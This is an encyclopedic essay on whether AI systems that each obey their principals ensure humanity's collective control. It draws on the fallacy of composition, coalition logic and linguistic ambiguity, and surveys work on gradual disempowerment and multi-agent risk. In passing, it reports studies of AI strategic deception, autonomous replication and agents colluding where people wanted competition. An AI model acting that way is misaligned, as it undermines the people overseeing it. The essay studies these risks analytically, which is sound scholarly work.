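# Does obedient AI keep humanity in control? The fallacy of composition in AI risk arguments

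## The inference from obedient AI to human control

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of concluding that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. For example, it would be a mistake to conclude that a child can carry a wall because the child can carry each of its bricks. Some researchers see the same mistake in the common reassurance that if each AI system does what the person or organisation behind it wants, then humanity controls what happens. This inference moves from a claim about single systems and their users to a claim about everybody and the course of events.

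Much of the technical work on AI safety deals only with the first half. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single AI system, often with a single human in the background. Meanwhile, companies increasingly build AI systems as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Groups of these agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and Hammond and colleagues expect large populations of them to serve as personal assistants and representatives. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from law and economics.

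### Obedience and two kinds of control

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the usual definition of obedience, which is that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers call this intent alignment, and "obedient AI" is a plainer name for a system that reliably meets the definition. Under this narrow definition, an obedient system may try and fail, as a willing human assistant may. Christiano also set aside the problem of working out the right thing to do.

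Hammond and colleagues point out that some writers use "alignment" in a broader sense, in which an aligned system also does what is good or beneficial. If this sense is broad enough, the inference holds by definition, because a system that caused humanity to lose control would not count as aligned. But that doesn't show whether the obedience engineers aim for is enough, so the inference is open to debate only in the narrow sense.

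A principal has individual control when it can direct and correct its own AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats obedience as sufficient for individual control, because it expects a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend to remain controllable. It does not treat obedience as necessary, since developers might keep a disobedient system in check with other safeguards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes shutting down, repairing and dismantling a system among the means of controlling it when ordinary instructions have stopped working.

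Collective control, by contrast, is the power of people together to settle on an outcome and bring it about, so that a different choice would have led to a different outcome. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition, drawing on cybernetics and management theory. On their account, people are in control if they can set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. Humanity reliably gets the sunrise it wants but does not control it, because the sun would rise anyway. A population also lacks control if it cannot settle on a goal or cannot reach it.

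The ability to stop something is therefore too weak a test of control. Critch and Krueger call a technology unstoppable when no collective of humans could reverse or stop its transformative effects, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. A technology that can be stopped can still lead to disaster. They mention the possibility of an extinction that humanity could have prevented at every point but never did. A unanimous decision would have saved those people, but it would be odd to say they were in control.

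### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. Every AI system that matters to the course of events acts for a principal.
2. Each of these systems reliably tries to do what its principal intends.
3. A principal whose system does so can direct and correct it.
4. If every principal can direct and correct its own system, then people together can settle on outcomes and bring them about. (This is the missing premise.)
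5. Therefore people together can settle on outcomes and bring them about, which is to say that humanity has collective control.

The everyday version goes straight from line 3 to line 5. But lines 1 to 3 show only that each principal controls its own AI system. The conclusion replaces "each principal" with "people together" and "an AI system" with "outcomes". Chin and colleagues object to the second change in particular. They observe that discussions of the subject often blur the difference between losing control of AI systems and losing the ability to influence the world, and imply that the first leads to the second when it is not always clear how.

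The change from "each" to "together" is easy to miss in ordinary speech. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". A few sentences later he spoke of what "we" want, and of a misaligned system working at cross purposes to humanity. He was explaining a term, not arguing for a conclusion, so it would be unfair to accuse him of a fallacy. Still, he moved from "you", which refers to one user, to "we", which may refer to some eight billion people who want different things.

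Line 4 can fail without any AI system misbehaving. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that some institutions rely on participation taking effort. A public body can cope with the comments, applications and filings it receives partly because each one takes somebody time. If everyone had an obedient assistant, there might be more submissions than any staff could handle. Each person would have directed their assistant and could have stopped it, but nobody would have chosen to make public consultation unworkable. People could perhaps still agree on a fee or a cap, but that would depend on legislatures, courts and habits of cooperation, none of which appears in lines 1 to 3.

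Line 1 has a smaller version of the same problem. Many principals are companies or ministries, and saying that a ministry intends something assumes that its members' wishes combine into a single intention. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder only if its members are organised enough and agree enough that it can be modelled as a single person. They consider it an open research question when that condition holds.

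None of this shows that line 4 is false. It looks quite reasonable for a small group with a shared aim and a working way to make decisions. But line 4 is a claim about how people's separate powers combine, and it needs its own evidence.

### Three neighbouring questions

The inference assumes that AI systems are obedient, but many of the best-known worries about AI are about whether they will be. The discussion of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, focuses on whether AI systems will tend to use their capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, using evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. They judged this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence,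 not a probability. They left out what an earlier edition of the international report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Unlike deception, passive loss of control is compatible with obedience, so it is relevant to the question here.

Whether principals want good things is a separate question. An obedient system in the hands of a terrorist is dangerous, and somebody might even instruct an AI system to undermine human control. But line 4 can fail even without bad people. Hammond and colleagues concede that obedient agents can do little to help when principals are egregiously at odds, but they also think that zero-sum situations are fairly rare and that well-meaning people often end up in conflict.

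If a handful of people command all the obedient AI, power is so concentrated that most of humanity has lost control, and line 5 is false. But the outcome still depends on human choices, since a different choice by the handful would produce a different world. The composition problem in its purest form is whether events can stop depending on anyone's choices, including those of the powerful, while every AI system follows its instructions.

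### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The most developed case for answering yes comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, who first published the thesis in January of that year. They describe a slow loss of human influence over economies, culture and states, with no machine uprising and no sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument consists of six claims:

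1. The large systems that people live in, such as economies and governments, at present broadly serve human preferences, but nothing makes them do so automatically.
2. Two things keep them in line. People influence them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
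4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one aggravates trouble in the rest. Companies that gain by replacing workers can spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings them further gains.
6. If the drift goes far enough, humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The loss would be effectively irreversible, and Kulveit and colleagues count it as an existential catastrophe.

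They argue that society can drift in this way while each AI system follows its own local goals. A firm's AI serves the firm and a ministry's AI serves the ministry, but no AI has the job of keeping society as a whole good for people. They conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough.

Claims 2 and 3 bear most directly on the missing premise. If they are right, line 4 has been roughly true so far because states have depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and so have had to keep them reasonably content. This has nothing to do with obedient machines. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens content. Obedient machines don't restore that reason, since they replace workers as completely as disobedient ones do, and they may well replace more because employers will trust them with more. Kulveit and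 colleagues call the older dependence implicit alignment, and it also gives them a reply to the objection that humanity never controlled outcomes in the first place. The argument depends mostly on claim 3, which is hard to judge from experience because no society has yet run without human labour.

### Where the denial came from

Doubts about the inference are older than this thesis. In 2020, Critch and Krueger classified delegation to AI by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order. Single/single delegation involves one stakeholder and one system, single/multi involves one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single involves several stakeholders sharing one system, and multi/multi involves several of each. They found that most technical research on catastrophic risk at the time dealt with the single/single case.

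Critch and Krueger thought that case would not last. Their multiplicity thesis is that success with one human and one powerful system soon creates incentives to increase both numbers. Outsiders want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The owners can earn money by selling copies, and rival groups try to reproduce its abilities. So the better engineers get at making a single AI system obedient, the sooner there will be many systems serving many principals, and line 4 is doubtful under those conditions. Critch and Krueger did not call it false. They described both a pessimistic view and an optimistic one, on which people would coordinate their use of AI by non-technical means, much as governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They declined to predict which view would prove right, and urged researchers to prepare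 for multi/multi delegation before the world needed it.

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, with Kulveit among its many co-authors, is blunter. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", it states that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. Its categories of failure include conflict, which is expected when the agents' principals have diverging interests, but also miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Experimenters have since looked for such effects in groups of AI agents, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) argues that individual alignment does not guarantee collective alignment.

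Großmann, writing in November 2026, states the denial in its most general form as part of a broader argument that alignment is not a complete solution. He first argues that alignment has no well-defined target, because human intentions conflict and change, and AI systems may shift the values by which people judge them. He then argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use, because general verification runs into proven computational limits and rare failures add up over millions of uses. Both arguments are objections to line 2. Only his remaining claim, that alignment would not be sufficient even if engineers achieved it, concerns the inference.

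He argues that if each model's alignment is supposed to justify releasing it, that alignment has to survive interaction with other aligned models. If researchers find they need a separate notion of alignment for the group, then aligning its members did not guarantee that the group would be aligned. The same problem arises when the group interacts with human institutions that have their own incentives. Alignment therefore has to be established separately at each level of organisation.

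Großmann writes in one place that "Alignment does not compose" and elsewhere that it does not *generally* compose. His evidence supports at most the second, weaker claim. He admits that the experiments he cites use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a sceptic can always reply that the agents were slightly disobedient to begin with.

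The researcher Tom Davidson, the main defender of the inference, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful and highly capable AI to advise them. But he grants that there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment. He guesses, in what he calls very rough notes, that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson therefore accepts that line 4 can fail, but disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how likely that is.

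## Evidence from logic: when a truth about parts fails for the whole

Line 4 of the inference starts from something true of each principal separately and asserts something similar of all of them together. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say when a step like that is safe. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division* (1999), compare two arguments about a chair:

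- All parts of this chair are wooden. Therefore this chair is wooden.
- All parts of this chair are cheap. Therefore this chair is cheap.

The argument about wood is sound, but the argument about price fails because a chair designed by Gerrit Rietveld may be made of cheap materials and still be expensive. Both arguments have the same form, so the form can't be what makes the argument about wood good.

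### From Aristotle to the textbooks

Aristotle described the fallacy of composition differently in two books. In *Sophistical Refutations* it is a confusion about how to group words. His example, as explained in *Composition and Division* by the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, is "five is two and three". This is true of two and three together, but absurd if it means that five equals two and five equals three. Another ICAR example is closer to the subject of control. A person who can carry the table and can carry the cupboard can't necessarily carry both at once. In the *Rhetoric* the fallacy is a mistake about things, in which a speaker asserts of a whole what is true of its parts and relies on the audience to supply the assumption that connects them. Gough and Daniel (2009) trace the modern understanding to the *Rhetoric* in *The Fallacy of Composition*.

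Aristotle may have made this mistake in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he suggested that since the eye, hand and foot each have a function, a human being must have one too. But according to Fallacy Files' *Composition*, an organ's function is what it does to help the body live, and a whole person has no function in that sense.

Modern writers use the term "fallacy of composition" loosely, as Finocchiaro points out in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014). Some mean a shift in how a word applies to a group. A bus uses more petrol than a car, but it doesn't follow that all buses together use more than all cars together. Others mean transferring a property from the parts of an object to the object, or from the members of a group to the group. Grazing cattle on common land benefits one farmer, but may benefit nobody if every farmer does it.

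The reverse mistake is the fallacy of division, which assigns a property of the whole to its parts. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of a cabinet that is irresolute even though its ministers may all be very resolute, because they want different things. Similarly, if people lost control of events, it would not follow that some AI system had disobeyed, and investigators who looked only for a disobedient system might find nothing.

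Finocchiaro (2013) observes in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* that an argument from parts to whole sometimes fails because the parts only seemed to have the property. A disaster among AI systems that only looked obedient would therefore be evidence against line 2, but not for or against line 4.

### Which properties pass to the whole

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a property "expansive" if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Fallacy Files gives visibility as an example, since an object with visible parts is visible. Invisibility is not expansive, because the cells of the human body are invisible but the body is visible. An argument from parts to whole is valid by definition when the property is expansive, but nobody can know that a property is expansive without already knowing that it passes to the whole. The concept is more useful for ruling properties out, because that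 takes only one counterexample.

"Is controlled by its principal" can be true of every member of a group but false of the group. If every dog in a park is on a lead held by its owner, the group is not on a lead held by its owner, because "its owner" refers to a different person for each dog and to nobody for the group. Giving all the leads to one person would supply an owner but would not solve the problem, since someone who can restrain any one of ten large dogs may not be able to restrain all ten at once. Similarly, a single principal with thousands of obedient AI systems could correct any one of them but might be unable to keep track of what they were doing together.

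William Rowe concluded in *Mind* in 1962, in a passage that Gough and Daniel quote, that "we can have no formal or general characterisation of the fallacy of composition". He pointed out that some arguments from parts to whole are good, such as the inference that a desk is metal because all its parts are. If Rowe was right, nobody can tell whether the inference about AI is fallacious from its form alone. They have to examine what control is and how the people and systems in question are connected.

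Richard Cole replied in the same journal that such arguments are perfectly valid once someone writes out the premise they leave unstated. Edwards (1968), in *Composition and the Cosmological Argument*, adopted this view and gave an example:

1. If all the parts of a machine weigh exactly one pound, the machine weighs exactly one pound.
2. The parts of this machine each weigh exactly one pound.
3. Therefore the machine weighs exactly one pound.

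The reasoning has the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", which is valid whatever A and B are, but premise 1 is false. Edwards proposed checking such premises against experience. People often find machines that weigh more than any one of their parts, but they never find a chair that isn't brown when all its parts are.

Line 4 is the "if" premise in the inference about AI. It fails Edwards's check if it is meant to cover every group of principals, because ministers with loyal and competent staff can still form a cabinet that decides nothing. If it is meant to cover only humanity, it is harder to check, because there is only one humanity and it has not yet handed most of its work to AI.

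Edwards faced a similar difficulty in defending the cosmological argument for the existence of God. One version of that argument holds that the universe must have an outside cause because each of its parts has one, but there is only one universe to examine. Edwards answered that smaller wholes all follow the rule, and that making an exception for the universe would beg the question. (He thought the more doubtful premise was that every part of nature has an outside cause.) A defender of line 4 can't use this answer, because smaller groups do not all follow the rule. Even if they did, humanity might be too different from them. David Hume raised that kind of doubt about reasoning from parts of the universe to the whole when he asked, in a passage Finocchiaro discusses, whether watching a hair grow could teach anyone how a man comes into being.

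### Absolute, relative and structural properties

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer a more informative test: a property passes from parts to whole only if it is both absolute and structure-independent. A property is absolute if people can establish it without comparing the thing to a standard. Being wooden is absolute, but being cheap is relative, since a cheap house costs far more than an expensive chair. A property is structure-independent if it doesn't depend on how the parts fit together.

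| | The arrangement of the parts doesn't matter | The arrangement of the parts matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | Green, wooden: passes to the whole | Triangular, poisonous: does not pass |
| **Relative** | Light, small: does not pass | Strong, poor: does not pass |

Four triangles can form a larger triangle, but they can also form a rectangle. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. A machine made of light parts may be heavy for a machine. World-class football players may make a poor team, because people judge teams by a different standard and because the players have to work well together.

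"Is controlled by its principal" has the same two problems as "world-class". The standard for the parts differs from the standard for the whole. An assistant only has to follow its instructions and stop when told to. It could do that perfectly even if people were no better able to settle on outcomes together.

Whether a truth about the parts holds for the whole can also depend on how the parts are arranged. Suppose one person sets their heater to 24 degrees and another sets their cooler to 18. If the machines are in separate rooms, both owners get the temperature they want. If they are in the same room, the machines work against each other, and the temperature may settle at a level neither owner chose. The machines, owners and settings are the same in both cases, and each machine obeys its owner. The owners could agree on a temperature, but that depends on how they get along.

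Critics have found exceptions to the test. Ritola (2009), in *Commentary on Gough & Daniel*, observes that a mattress with soft parts is usually soft, although softness is relative. He also objects that something with square parts need not be square, although squareness is absolute. The second example only counts against a test that ignores arrangement, since van Eemeren and Grootendorst would call squareness structure-dependent. But the mattress does count against their claim that relative properties never pass to the whole. Separately, Finocchiaro argued that the test gives at best necessary, not sufficient, conditions for a property to pass to the whole. It is safer to treat a failed test as a sign that the argument needs further support. For control, that support would have to concern how the principals are connected.

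### Why control does not add up like weight

Unlike being wooden, control is a relation between a controller and something controlled. If C(p, s) means that p controls s, lines 1 to 3 establish C(p₁, s₁), C(p₂, s₂) and so on for every principal and its AI system. The conclusion is C(P, E), where P is people as a group and E is the course of events. E includes more than AI systems, so even complete control over every system would not determine how much control people had over harvests, epidemics or one another.

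Some relations do carry over from parts to wholes. If two piles have the same number of bricks, and each brick in the left pile is heavier than its partner in the right pile, then the left pile is heavier, because weights add. The equal number matters. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst point out that an elephant eats more than a mouse, but this doesn't show that elephants as a group eat more than mice, since there are many more mice.

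Control does not simply add up across principals, because one principal's success can cancel another's. If one person runs a heater and another runs a cooler in the same room, each succeeds only to the extent that the other fails. Successes can also reinforce each other, as when two neighbours each direct a machine to clear half of a shared road. Calculating the principals' total control therefore requires more than a list of who controls which system. It also requires knowing which outcomes each system affects and what happens when the principals disagree.

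Elder (2000), in *Physicalism and the Fallacy of Composition*, makes a comparable argument about causation, which is also a relation. He argues that even if each event in a huge collection of events among microscopic particles causes some event in a second collection, it does not follow that the first collection as a whole causes anything. He also claims that it is unbelievable that the whole collection causes anything, which is more controversial, but the logical point doesn't depend on that claim.

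Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* gives an engineering example close to the AI case. Every part of a machine may be in perfect condition and function as intended, yet the machine won't work unless the parts fit together. A working carburettor is useless in the wrong car. Testing whether an AI system does what its principal intends is like testing the carburettor. The test is worth doing, since a broken carburettor won't work in any car, but passing it is not evidence that the car will work.

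### How common the mistake is

Logicians disagree about how often people commit the fallacy of composition. Richard Whately wrote in 1826 that no fallacy was more common or more likely to deceive. Howard Kahane wrote in a 1973 textbook that real, non-trivial examples were unusual, which he thought was why textbooks had to invent silly ones. Economists tend to side with Whately. Many regard the fallacy as the worst trap in their subject, because a policy that suits one household may not suit a whole economy.

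Finocchiaro has been the more persistent doubter. He once said he suspected that logically incorrect arguments were rare outside textbooks, though he later explained that he had meant to raise a question, not to claim that fallacies were an illusion. In his 2013 paper he used "fallacy" in the traditional sense, to mean a common kind of argument that seems correct but isn't. He argued that the fallacy of composition does not qualify, because people use the name for several kinds of argument, including analogies and generalisations from too few cases. The bad ones all oversimplify how small things combine into large ones. He therefore prefers the term "argument of composition", which covers both good and bad arguments.

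In *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, Trudy Govier maintains that the fallacy of composition is real and important, but denies that every step from individuals to a group is a mistake. A terrific tenor and a brilliant soprano may sing a poor duet, because they have to harmonise. But she thinks people can sometimes justify the step by showing that the group is organised, that it has representatives with the authority to act for it, and that its members consent at least tacitly. The Canadian parliament, for example, can adopt a policy that is then Canada's policy. But if 200,000 people protest in Paris and about a hundred of them smash windows, nobody can say whether the crowd approves without evidence of how the others respond, since it has no representatives to speak for it. Govier is writing about beliefs and attitudes, but her conditions also matter for control, because people can hardly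 steer events together if they have no way to form a common intention. Humanity as a whole looks more like the crowd than like Canada, although it contains many organised groups.

Finocchiaro also suggested looking for the fallacy where one person accuses another of it, and then checking the accusation. He did this in a later paper, *Do Arguments for Global Warming Commit a Fallacy of Composition?* (2023). Some scholars had alleged that the argument for global warming commits the fallacy because it combines temperatures from different regions. Finocchiaro replied that the step from the temperature of the parts to the temperature of the whole earth is deductively valid. He suggested that the critics had confused this step with the claim that all the effects of warming are harmful, which is a hasty generalisation. Since an accusation of the fallacy can itself be mistaken, the accusation against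 those who trust in obedient AI needs the same scrutiny.

### A fallacy or an unstated premise

Paul Samuelson's 1955 economics textbook, which Finocchiaro quotes, defined the fallacy as alleging that what is true of a part is "on that account alone" true of the whole. By this definition, people who argue that obedient AI keeps humanity in control commit the fallacy only if they rely on obedience alone. Davidson does not commit it, because he also relies on a claim, which may be false, about what truthful AI advisers would do for leaders.

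Casual versions of the reassurance are harder to judge because the speaker often mentions only obedience. Ritola recommends reading them charitably, by attributing to the speaker a premise that covers only the property at issue and allows exceptions. Hardly anyone believes that whatever is true of parts is true of wholes, so critics should not assume that the speaker does. For example, Ritola expects ice hockey teams with better players on their preseason rosters to do better. He knows he will sometimes be wrong, but past seasons give him some reason for the expectation. On a charitable reading, the reassurance about AI is that people who control their own systems will *probably* keep control collectively.

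This reading avoids the logical error, but the argument still lacks some of the evidence it needs. Ritola can draw on many past hockey seasons, but nobody has seen a society in which obedient machines do most of the work. Present experience is a good guide to such a society only if Kulveit and colleagues are wrong that people's influence depends largely on their labour.

Cole's method can be too charitable, because it can make any argument valid. "The moon is round, so taxes are too high" becomes valid with the added premise that if the moon is round, taxes are too high. This doesn't defend the argument, because there is no reason to believe the added premise. Writing out line 4 therefore does little by itself to support the inference, though it lets people who disagree about AI stop arguing about whether anyone has committed a fallacy.

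### Bad arguments with true conclusions

Someone who infers that a chair is cheap because its parts are cheap has reasoned badly, but the chair may still be cheap. Likewise, humanity might keep control in a world of obedient AI even if the usual argument for expecting this fails. Pointing out the fallacy shows only that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. To show that humanity would lose control, critics need evidence about what would happen, such as the claims of Kulveit and colleagues about labour and the state.

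Govier and Ritola disagree about whether someone who reaches a true conclusion in this way is right only by luck. Govier's example is a biscuit whose visible parts are all brown. She thinks anyone who infers that the whole biscuit is brown is right by luck, because the general pattern of reasoning is unreliable. Ritola answers that a person who understands colour knows that this property carries over from parts to whole, and so isn't relying on luck. His answer seems right for colour, but it would help a defender of line 4 only if we understood collective control as well as we understand colour.

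It would be equally wrong to claim that alignment never composes. Some groups of obedient systems escape their principals' collective control, but this doesn't show that all of them do, just as the Rietveld chair doesn't show that every chair with cheap parts is expensive. If the owners of the heater and the cooler agree on 21 degrees, obedient machines will help them reach it, whereas disobedient machines might not. Großmann's unqualified slogan is therefore false in cases like this.

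A whole can even have a good property that its parts lack. Gough and Daniel mention that singers of average ability can make an excellent choir. Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even parties with democratic aims tend to fall under the rule of a few leaders, and that a democratic society must therefore go the same way. Finocchiaro reports that Robert Dahl and Seymour Martin Lipset later disagreed. Dahl objected that a democratic society lets its parties compete, while a party does not allow such competition within itself. Lipset added that a society can have constitutional checks that parties and trade unions lack. If they are right, a country can be democratic even if none of its parties is, and a society with enough rivalry and checks might also keep collective control when some of its AI systems disobey.

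## Evidence from language: what "humanity stays in control" can mean

In public debate, the argument's conclusion is usually shortened to something like "humanity stays in control". Sentences like this have several meanings, and obedient AI guarantees only some of them. Linguists and philosophers have studied this kind of ambiguity for decades.

### Each, together, and between them

"The girls smiled" is true only if each girl smiled, but "the girls gathered" can't mean that each girl gathered, because one girl can't gather. Linguists call "smile" a distributive predicate and "gather" a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a predicate as distributive if its meaning alone ensures that it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive, but "form a circle" is not.

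Champollion, in *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity*, proposes adding the word "each" to test whether a predicate is distributive. "Three people sneezed" means the same as "three people each sneezed", so "sneeze" is distributive. Many predicates allow both distributive and collective readings, so "three people built a raft" might describe three rafts or one.

"Control an AI" is ambiguous in the same way as "build a raft". "Ann and Ben control an AI" can mean that each of them controls one or that they control one jointly. The linguist Godehard Link explained the first reading by supposing that the sentence contains a silent "each", which he wrote as an operator, D. "D[control an AI]" is true of a group if every individual in it controls an AI, even if each controls a different one and the group cannot do anything together.

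Without an explicit "each", listeners tend to prefer the joint reading. Champollion describes a study in which German speakers read sentences like "They built a raft", and four out of five participants did not take them to be about each person separately. If "people control AI" works the same way, an audience may hear a claim about people as a group when the speaker has evidence only about individuals.

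Sentences that mention two groups can also have a cumulative reading. On this reading, "Three boys invited four girls" is true if each boy invited at least one of the girls and each girl got an invitation from at least one of the boys. The boys didn't have to act as a group, and no boy had to invite all four girls. English speakers often make this reading explicit by adding "between them".

Some collective predicates require more of a group than others do. Ants are numerous just because there are many of them. But "the Marines invaded Grenada" would not be true if a large number of marines had landed there without authorisation, because it implies that the Marines acted as an organisation. "Humanity chose this future" similarly implies that humanity acted collectively, whereas "humanity holds the controls" could be true merely because somebody holds each one.

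People also accept sentences about groups as true despite exceptions, such as "the reporters asked the president questions" when several reporters kept quiet. "Humans control AI" might likewise pass as true if only a few hundred people out of eight billion controlled it. The exceptions are easier to miss with the singular noun "humanity", since we can say humanity has walked on the Moon although only twelve people have. Grammar can't show whether humanity is also an agent with coherent preferences.

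### Four readings of the sentence

As before, let C(p, s) mean that person p controls AI system s. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". "Humanity stays in control" can then mean at least four things:

- **Everyone has an AI.** Every person controls some AI system: ∀p ∃s C(p, s).
- **Every AI has a controller.** For every AI system, some person controls it: ∀s ∃p C(p, s).
- **People hold all the controls between them.** Every person controls some system, and every system has someone who controls it: ∀p ∃s C(p, s) and ∀s ∃p C(p, s).
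- **People together can choose the outcome.** There are at least two possible outcomes, people can settle on one of them, and for each there is a combination of actions that would bring it about: ∀o ∃a (a produces o).

The last formula leaves out the part about settling on an outcome, which needs separate treatment.

A small example shows how the readings are related. Ann and Ben farm a field beside a river, and AI systems operate the sluice gates. Tomorrow the field will be either wet or dry.

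| Situation | Everyone has an AI | Every AI has a controller | They hold all the controls between them | Some combination of their actions makes the field wet, and another makes it dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls one gate system, and the gates determine the water level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each controls one gate system, but the river is so high that the field floods anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
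| Ann controls both gate systems and Ben controls none | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each controls one gate system, and nobody controls a third, which works a gate on another field | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody controls the gate systems, but Ann and Ben can flood or drain the field with a hand valve | No | No | No | Yes |

If people hold all the controls between them, then everyone has an AI and every AI has a controller. Apart from these two implications, no single column implies another. For example, people in the flood case hold every control but cannot choose the outcome, while people in the hand valve case can choose the outcome without controlling any AI.

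Lines 1 to 3 of the inference establish only that every AI that matters has a controller, not that everyone has an AI. They could all be true even if Ann controlled every one of those AIs, because ∃p ∀s C(p, s) (one person controls every system) implies ∀s ∃p C(p, s) (every system has a controller).

The last column has a "yes" even when Ann controls both gate systems, because Ann and Ben as a pair can do anything Ann can do alone. By the same reasoning, humanity under an all-powerful dictator would still be "able" to choose its future. Collective control also requires people to settle on the outcome together.

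### What a group can force

The logician Marc Pauly developed a precise way to reason about what groups can do. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, introduced the formula ⟨C⟩φ, which means that the members of group C can guarantee that φ is true. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sets out the definition in terms of a game in which all the players move at once:

⟨C⟩φ is true if C has a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever moves the other players make.

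The group therefore needs a plan that works whatever the others do.

Wang's example is the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin. Neither player can guarantee that the coins match, and neither can guarantee that they differ. Wang calls this full inability. Together, the two players have full control, because they can guarantee either result. Collective control requires something like full control, since a different choice must lead to a different outcome. Humanity doesn't have this control over the sunrise, because it can't guarantee that the sun won't rise.

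A disobedient AI is like an extra player, so people need a plan that works whatever it does. An obedient AI is more like a tool, so its moves count as its principal's moves. If every AI is obedient and nothing else interferes, humans are the only players. In Pauly's logic, all the players together can force any outcome that some combination of their moves would produce. The inference from obedient AI to human control is therefore close to valid if "control" means only that, for each possible outcome, some combination of human actions would bring it about.

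This result depends on generous assumptions. In Pauly's logic, everyone's moves together determine the outcome, so bad weather has to count as another player. Obedient systems may also try to carry out an instruction and fail. But the main limitation is how weak the conclusion is.

### "We can always switch it off"

Suppose ten companies each run one AI system and each can switch off its own. In Pauly's logic, if two groups with no members in common can each guarantee an outcome, together they can guarantee both outcomes. Applied repeatedly, this rule implies that the ten companies together can switch off all ten systems, so in this case the members' separate powers combine into a power of the whole group.

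Nine of the companies can't shut down all the systems, however, because the tenth can keep its own running. Each company's control over its own system therefore gives it a veto over a general shutdown. Making the systems more obedient doesn't weaken this veto, and may strengthen it, because an obedient system will keep running when its owner wants it to. A government with its own switch could override the veto, but the companies' control of their systems doesn't imply that such a switch exists.

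The word "always" in "we can always switch it off" adds the claim that the ability will last. Pauly's formula concerns a single round of a game, and people may lose by next year an ability they have this year. They might also remain able to switch off the systems but lose the ability to do so while keeping hospitals open. If the sentence is supposed to reassure people, it should mean that they can switch the systems off with consequences they could accept.

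### Joint ability and coordination

A group has the joint ability to bring about an outcome if some combination of its members' actions would produce it, even if the members can't coordinate on that combination. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to meet but forgot to say at which of two cafés, and their phones are dead. Each has an obedient car that will drive to either café. They have the joint ability to meet, since both could go to the same one, but if each picks at random, they will meet only half the time. Ten friends in the same position would also have the joint ability to meet, but the chance of them all picking the same café would be 1 in 512.

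In *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, Hawke observes that coalition logic bypasses problems like this, apparently by assuming that cooperating agents can communicate perfectly. A working phone would help Ann and Ben, but they might still fail to meet if each insists on a different café.

Critch and Krueger test whether a technology is unstoppable by asking what people could do if they all suddenly agreed, so their test is about joint ability. The ten companies could jointly shut everything down, and they might all prefer that to the present race, but each might keep its system running because it expects the others to do the same. Line 4 of the inference is plausible if it is only about joint ability, but it also requires that people can coordinate, which obedience alone doesn't ensure.

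### Control without controlling AI

For Chin and colleagues, being in control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, so it is not enough that people could act together. They distinguish between an entity that sets goals and the system it uses to achieve them. An entity can be one person or a loose community. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to rewrite modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly. The group met regularly to criticise drafts, and its members shared an idea of what mathematics should be.

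On their account, an entity needs four things to be in control:

- It must be able to set goals and change them.
- It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts must fit well enough with one another and with its overall goals.

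AI can undermine any of these without taking control itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such courts lose capacity, much like the overloaded public bodies Großmann describes.

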